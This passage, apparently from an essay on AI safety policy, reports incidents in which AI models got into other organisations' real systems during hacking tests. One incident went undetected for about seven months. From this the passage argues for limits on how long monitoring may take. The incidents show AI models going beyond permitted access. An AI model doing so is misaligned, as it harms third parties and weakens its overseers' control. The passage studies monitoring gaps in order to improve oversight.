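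Records also help only if someone searches them thoroughly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's models got into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them in July. It had missed some transcripts, and found the fourth incident, which dated from January, only in August, while collecting records to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other incidents as serious.

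The later search shows that AI can examine enormous numbers of records. But the delay of about seven months was longer than the interval between tests in any of the policies above, and hacking horizons grow 2.8-fold in that time on AISI's February trend. The delay was this long even though the incidents happened in tests, where staff had every reason to look. The developer should therefore set a limit on a monitor's delay and count that delay as part of the time that *G* has to cover.

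Some harms happen too fast for anyone to respond, and a developer can't undo an attack or take back instructions for a weapon. Developers can also monitor a model only on their own computers, so if a company publishes a model's weights, the safety margin has to cover every tool anyone will add for as long as copies exist.
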